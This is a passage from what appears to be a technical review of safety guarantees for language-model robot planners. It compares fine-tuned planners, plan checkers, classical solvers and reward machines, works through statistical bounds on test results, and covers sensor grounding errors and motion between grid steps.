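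Large models often made the same kind of mistake. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest model, but almost one in five of its workable plans was dangerous. The largest of 18 open models had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the share of tasks on which each model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. Fine-tuning on explicit rules does not directly address this weakness, and neither SafeGen-LLM nor SLoSa tests for it.

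Larger general models perform unevenly across planning domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 planetary rover problems, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. An earlier benchmark, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), also found reasoning models weakest where actions depend on one another in complex ways.

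Small fine-tuned models are cheap to run, keep data private and work without a network connection. SLoSa's smallest planner used 3.9 GB of memory on a robot's onboard computer, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GB. These advantages strongly favor small models over calling a large model for every plan, but only weakly favor them over a classical planner, which also runs offline and on modest hardware.

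The fine-tuned model's remaining advantage over a classical planner is that it accepts ordinary language, but a small model can also translate the request and leave the planning to a solver. In SLoSa's robot-arm demonstration, the fine-tuned model worked from PDDL3 problems that OPTIC could also have read, but Xu and colleagues do not report how OPTIC performs on them.

A solver can also help general models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language-model agents write and repair a PDDL description for a solver. On four sets of planning problems, this approach raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

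Fine-tuning can make such a system cheaper. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a small local model to choose the next repair step, such as fixing the syntax or adding a missing fact. They trained it on GPT-5-mini runs that had ended in a valid plan. The cost of choosing steps fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task, and the success rate was at least as high as GPT-5-mini's. The saving does not apply to the repairs themselves, most of which still require a call to a language model. If the small model chooses badly, the system may need extra repair steps or fail to find a plan, but the validator still checks every plan against the PDDL description.

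## Which formal guarantees survive and which are lost

The statement that a robot is safe combines five claims. A model checker, validator or solver can prove only the claim about the plan.

| Claim | Example of a failure | Usual support |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning: the formula expresses what people want | A drone formula omits the order of the visits | Human review, or a vote among translations as in SELP |
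| Grounding: the facts in the formula match reality | A detector misses a pedestrian | An assumption in most designs |
| World model: the model covers everything that can happen | A traffic model leaves out drivers who run red lights | Expert knowledge, or a model that allows every change of facts |
| Plan: the plan meets the formula in the world model | A path crosses an obstacle | A proof, or a success rate after fine-tuning |
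| Execution: the robot carries out the plan | An arm sets a block down in the wrong place | An assumption in most designs |

If all five claims hold throughout a mission, the robot does what people wanted. The probability of a failure is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each claim fails:

$$P(\text{failure})\le p_{\text{meaning}}+p_{\text{grounding}}+p_{\text{world}}+p_{\text{plan}}+p_{\text{execution}}.$$

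A correct checker that examines every plan reduces p_plan to zero and leaves the other four terms unchanged. This helps more when the model often writes unsafe plans. SafeNet's Mistral-7B wrote unsafe paths on 188 of 512 large maps (37%), so a check would remove most of the risk. SafeGen-LLM's best model wrote one unsafe plan in 200 (0.5%). If each of the other four claims failed in 1% of missions, a check would lower the bound only from 4.5% to 4%.

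Wang and colleagues assume three of the claims in their definitions. They assign a formula to each environment and state that a system that satisfies it achieves its goals without entering unsafe states. This holds only if the formula expresses what was intended, the facts it relies on are correct, and the environment stays as described. In their introduction, they list moving obstacles and people among what a robot must handle, but the obstacles in their grid test never move. If a person steps onto a planned path, the plan still satisfies its formula, but the world model is wrong.

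A proof about a plan also applies only to that plan. SafeNet's scorer, VAL and NuSMV can each verify that a training example follows the rules, but every plan the fine-tuned model writes later needs its own check. A long plan made of verified parts also needs its own check, unless the rules concern only single steps or adjacent ones and someone has checked the steps where the parts join.

### What a test result supports

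If nothing checks the model's output, any claim about its plans is statistical. Testing can estimate how often the plans satisfy the specification, provided the test problems are a random sample of those the robot will face.

On SafeNet's block task, 469 of 512 plans (91.6%) were safe, with a standard 95% interval of about 89% to 94%. Twenty-nine plans (5.7%) were unsafe, with an interval of 4% to 8%.

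Even a test without any violations leaves room for them. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 50 tests without a violation, the bound on the violation rate is 5.8%. To support a rate below one in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 tests without a violation, but SafeGen-LLM's main test had 200 problems. Larger tests are practical because one program can generate the problems and another can grade the plans. SLoSa's models typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan on a robot's onboard computer, so 3,000 plans would take less than a day.

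Low rates still produce violations if the robot plans often. At 0.5% per plan, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 independent plans is

$$1-0.995^{1000}\approx 99.3\%,$$

and the expected number is five. The rate of 0.5% is itself uncertain, because one unsafe plan in 200 is compatible with any true rate from about 0.01% to 2.8%. At the lower end, the probability of a violation in 1,000 plans would be about 12%.

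Real plans are often not independent. Suppose the robot has only 50 different tasks and does each 20 times, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The chance of any violation falls to about 22%, but the expected number of violations is still five because the robot repeats every faulty plan 20 times. In this situation, a developer should check the 50 plans once.

A change in the robot's tasks can make all of these figures wrong. An overall safe rate is a weighted average,

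$$s=\sum_k w_k\,s_k,$$

where s_k is the safe rate on tasks of type k and w_k is the share of such tasks. On small maps, SafeNet's Mistral-7B had a safe rate of 85.7%, with a 95% interval from about 82% to 89%. Its rates of 65.2% on medium maps and 55.9% on large ones lie far outside this interval. More tests on small maps would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to the rate on large maps.

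If 80% of a warehouse's maps were large and each other size made up 10%, the formula would give about 60%. This reweighting works only if the developer knows the new mix and has tested every type of task in it, because a new kind of rule has no s_k to insert. The conformal guarantee of HERACLEs has the same limit.

### How one misread event spreads

A checker with the correct formula can also give a wrong result if its sensor data is wrong. The workshop robot's reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the robot picks up the tool. If the camera system misidentifies another object as the tool, the machine moves to u₁ too early. It has no transition back, so it stays wrong even if every later reading is correct. Once the robot reaches the part, the machine moves to "done" and gives the full reward, although the robot never had the tool. If the sensor instead fails to detect the hot zone, the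 robot drives through it and the machine records no violation.

An accurate sensor does not solve this problem if the event is rare. In an example from Parac and colleagues, two of the 108 cells in an office contain a coffee machine. The sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when there is one, and correctly stays silent 99% of the time when there is none. The probability that a detection is real is

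$$\frac{0.99\cdot 2/108}{0.99\cdot 2/108+0.01\cdot 106/108}\approx 0.65.$$

About a third of the detections are therefore false. Dangerous events are also often rare, so if a robot stops at every alarm, many of its stops may be unnecessary. Waiting for more certainty delays its reaction to real dangers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways to track the machine's state when event detection is unreliable:

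- The simplest method accepts the most likely event at each step and moves the machine accordingly.
- Independent updating keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modeling trains a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history of observations.

The choice of method changed what the agents learned to do:

| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
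|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely event | Digs up worthless pyrite and heads for the depot | Often reverses through a red light | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs in the same places again and again | Waits for green | Wanders around outside the kitchen |
| Temporal dependency modeling | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

In the traffic task, the agent's camera faces forward, so an agent that reverses through the junction cannot see the light. Because the light is red less than half the time, "no violation" is the most likely event, and the tracked state never records a violation, even if the light was red. This is a serious flaw for a safety rule, because the method treats an unobserved danger as absent.

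Independent updating avoids this but counts the same evidence repeatedly. In the gold mine, one cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. After two digs there, the method estimates a 51% chance that the agent has gold, and after k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ. The true probability stays at 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell contained gold. The kitchen agent fails for the same reason. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, but after ten steps outside the door, the method estimates a 98% chance that it is done.

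Li and colleagues also prove that only temporal dependency modeling can always give the correct probabilities when the agent cannot observe everything. Suppose the estimated probability that an event has occurred is 50%, and a later observation shows that it never did. If the machine has no transition back, independent updating cannot lower the estimate.

Across the four test environments, including one with a simulated robot car, temporal dependency modeling performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels. A recurrent network without the reward machine made little progress. However, the predictor needs training data that include the true machine states, so Li and colleagues collected 2,000 labeled episodes per environment. They warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn from such data, and entering a hot zone is probably one of them.

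Parac and colleagues use independent updating, and their robots also have to learn the reward machine. In the main office tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. When 90% of positive readings were real, the agents solved all three tasks. At 80%, performance fell on the hardest task, which required visiting four places in order.

In a separate test at 80%, agents did well with sequences of up to three places, worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of an error-free run falls exponentially with task length. If each required reading were independently correct 80% of the time, the chance would be 51% for three places and 33% for five.

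When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with the correct handwritten reward machine did worse than agents with a learned one. Each step added a small probability that false readings had completed the task, and these probabilities accumulated until episodes ended too early. They accumulated more slowly in the learned machine. The experiments assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for example because a person is supervising.

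These methods make agents more reliable, but they do not prove that the robot avoids a forbidden event, because the estimated machine state is only an input to a learned policy.

### From simulation to the road

Errors in grounding also undermine DPO-AF's argument that a guarantee carries over from simulation to real driving. Yang and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. The controller decides only on the basis of visual observations.
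2. If the vision model performs equally well in simulation and in reality, the controller behaves consistently in both.
3. If the controller also meets the critical rules in simulation, it meets them in reality.

Step 2 relies on the object detector Grounded SAM, which was about equally accurate on simulated and real images at each level of confidence.

A detector can be equally accurate in simulation and in reality but behave differently, because its errors can be distributed differently. Suppose it misses pedestrians in 5% of images in both settings, and each pedestrian appears in ten consecutive images. In simulation, the misses are independent from image to image, so the detector almost never misses the same person in all ten. In reality, all ten images of one in every 20 pedestrians are missed, perhaps because of dark clothing, so the vehicle never notices those people.

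Overall accuracy can also differ between simulation and reality even when accuracy at each confidence level matches. If the detector is right 90% of the time at high confidence and 50% at low confidence, and 90% of simulated detections have high confidence, its overall accuracy in simulation is 86%. If only half of real detections have high confidence, its overall accuracy on them is 70%. The comparison also normally leaves out objects that the detector misses entirely, because they have no confidence score.

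Step 3 also has a gap, because the facts in the Carla runs appear to come from the simulator rather than from Grounded SAM. If so, those runs show how the controllers behave with correct facts, but not how they handle the detector's mistakes, even in simulation. The argument also covers only perception. It leaves out that real drivers may do things the simulated ones never do, and that real brakes take time to work.

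A sounder argument applies the proof to the road directly, without the simulator. This works if the detector gets every relevant fact right, the world model covers the traffic and the vehicle carries out its actions. If the detector misreads a relevant fact in a share q of drives, and the other conditions hold, at most a share q of drives can violate the rules. A developer would therefore have to measure q over whole drives on real roads. Accuracy on single images is not enough, because consecutive images often share the same error.

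### Motion between grid cells

A plan that passes every check can still lead to a collision between two of its steps. On SafeNet's small grid, the detour goes from (3,1) through (3,2) to (2,2), around the obstacle at (2,1). Suppose each cell is one meter square, the obstacle fills its cell and the robot is round. If the robot drives in straight lines between cell centers and turns on the spot, its center stays at least 0.5 meters from the obstacle, so a robot with a radius of 0.35 meters passes safely.

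Many robots cannot turn on the spot, and others lose time doing so. Suppose this one instead takes the corner as a quarter circle from (3,1) to (2,2), with a radius of 1 meter and its center at (2,1). The corner of the obstacle is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 meters from that center, so the robot's center passes within 0.29 meters of the corner. This is less than the robot's radius, so the robot hits the obstacle. The checker gives the same verdict in both cases because the list of cells is the same.

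A safety margin can close this gap. Between two checks that are Δt apart, a robot with top speed v is never farther than vΔt/2 from the nearest checked position. A robot with radius r therefore avoids an obstacle at all times if every checked position has a clearance greater than

$$r+\frac{v\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

A checker can enforce this margin by requiring robustness above it instead of above zero, provided that the formula measures distance to the obstacle. The simulated drone of Ping and colleagues can fly 5 meters between two checks, so its margin is 2.5 meters plus the drone's radius. A gap between two obstacles would have to be more than 5 meters wide, so the solver might find no path even where a safe one exists. Checking ten times per second reduces the 2.5 meters to 0.25 meters but makes the optimization problem larger.

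Discrete steps can also hide timing errors. The correct grid plan enters the goal at step 8, and the window closes at step 10. If each step should take one second but takes 1.3, the robot arrives after 10.4 seconds and misses the window. The plan includes waiting time, so a controller that follows the clock could shorten the wait and still arrive on time, but one that only carries out the actions in order would be late.

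### What a proof about motion requires

The neural planner of Sun and Shoukry brings movement itself into the proof. Its networks take the robot's state and return control commands, where a language model writes actions such as "move north". Sun and Shoukry describe the robot's next state x′, given its state x and command u, as

$$x'=f(x,u)+e,\qquad e\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(x,u),\,\sigma^2(x,u)\big).$$

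The function f is an approximate model of the robot's motion. It must be available during training, but a simulator is enough. A statistical model learned from data describes e, the error in f. The planner needs this statistical model only when the robot's task becomes known.

Sun and Shoukry correct the weights after ordinary training so that each small network corresponds to a transition in the finite model, which gives the probabilities of the robot's possible moves. This correspondence allows them to prove properties of the combined planner. None of the fine-tuning methods for language models has a comparable step. DPO and GRPO adjust the weights to improve a score, without restricting which network results.

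This proof also assumes that meaning and grounding are correct. Someone has to supply the right formula and an accurate map, and a labeling function must return the correct facts for each state. The proof addresses the world model and execution more directly because it accounts for the robot's motion errors. If the floor becomes wet after the team measures those errors, the model of them may no longer be accurate.

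The guarantee has limits even if every assumption is true. Normally distributed errors have no maximum size, so wherever the motion is uncertain, a proof can bound the probability of hitting an obstacle but cannot show that it is zero. The safety rule covers a fixed number of steps and constrains the robot's position only at those steps, so the margin for motion between checks is still necessary.

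### What each design proves

| Design | What the proof covers | What the proof depends on | If there is no safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model without an output check (SafeNet, SafeGen-LLM) | Nothing about a new plan; tests support a success rate | Future tasks that resemble the test problems | The model can still write a plan, and the robot may carry it out |
| Formula in the loss or the input (Logic-VLA, GraF-VTA) | Nothing about a new trajectory; tests support a success rate | Future formulas and scenes that resemble the tests | The network still returns movements |
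| Policy trained with a reward machine (ARM-FM, RM-VLM) | Nothing about the policy's safety | Not applicable | The policy keeps acting |
| DPO-AF controller that passes every check | The controller meets the rules in every run of the world model | Correct rules, facts and world model; every action succeeds | The method only ranks controllers for training and has no procedure for this case |
| Check of each finished plan (SafePilot) | An accepted plan meets the formula | A correct translation and planning model | The model tries again up to a limit, and then the robot has no plan |
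| Mask during generation (SELP) | A completed plan meets the formula | A correct translation; the automaton does not cover physical dead ends | The designers specify no response |
| Rules from the robot's map (RoboGuard) | The output meets the generated formulas | An accurate map and formulas that cover the dangers | The guardrail rejects the plan, and the robot can stand still |
| Translated formula with a solver (Ping and colleagues) | The path meets the formula at each time step | A correct translation, map and motion model | The system relaxes a deadline or another condition but keeps the obstacle rules |
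| Classical planner with PDDL3 rules (OPTIC) | The plan meets the goal and the rules | A correct PDDL3 description | A complete search can establish this, given enough time and memory |
| Conformal prediction (HERACLEs) | The robot completes at least a chosen share of missions on average | Missions like those used for calibration, and actions without errors | The theorem excludes this case; a person helps only when the model is unsure |
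| Library of verified networks (Sun and Shoukry) | The planner meets the LTL formula, subject to random motion errors | A correct formula, map, labeling function and motion model | Analysis of the finite model can reveal this before the robot moves |
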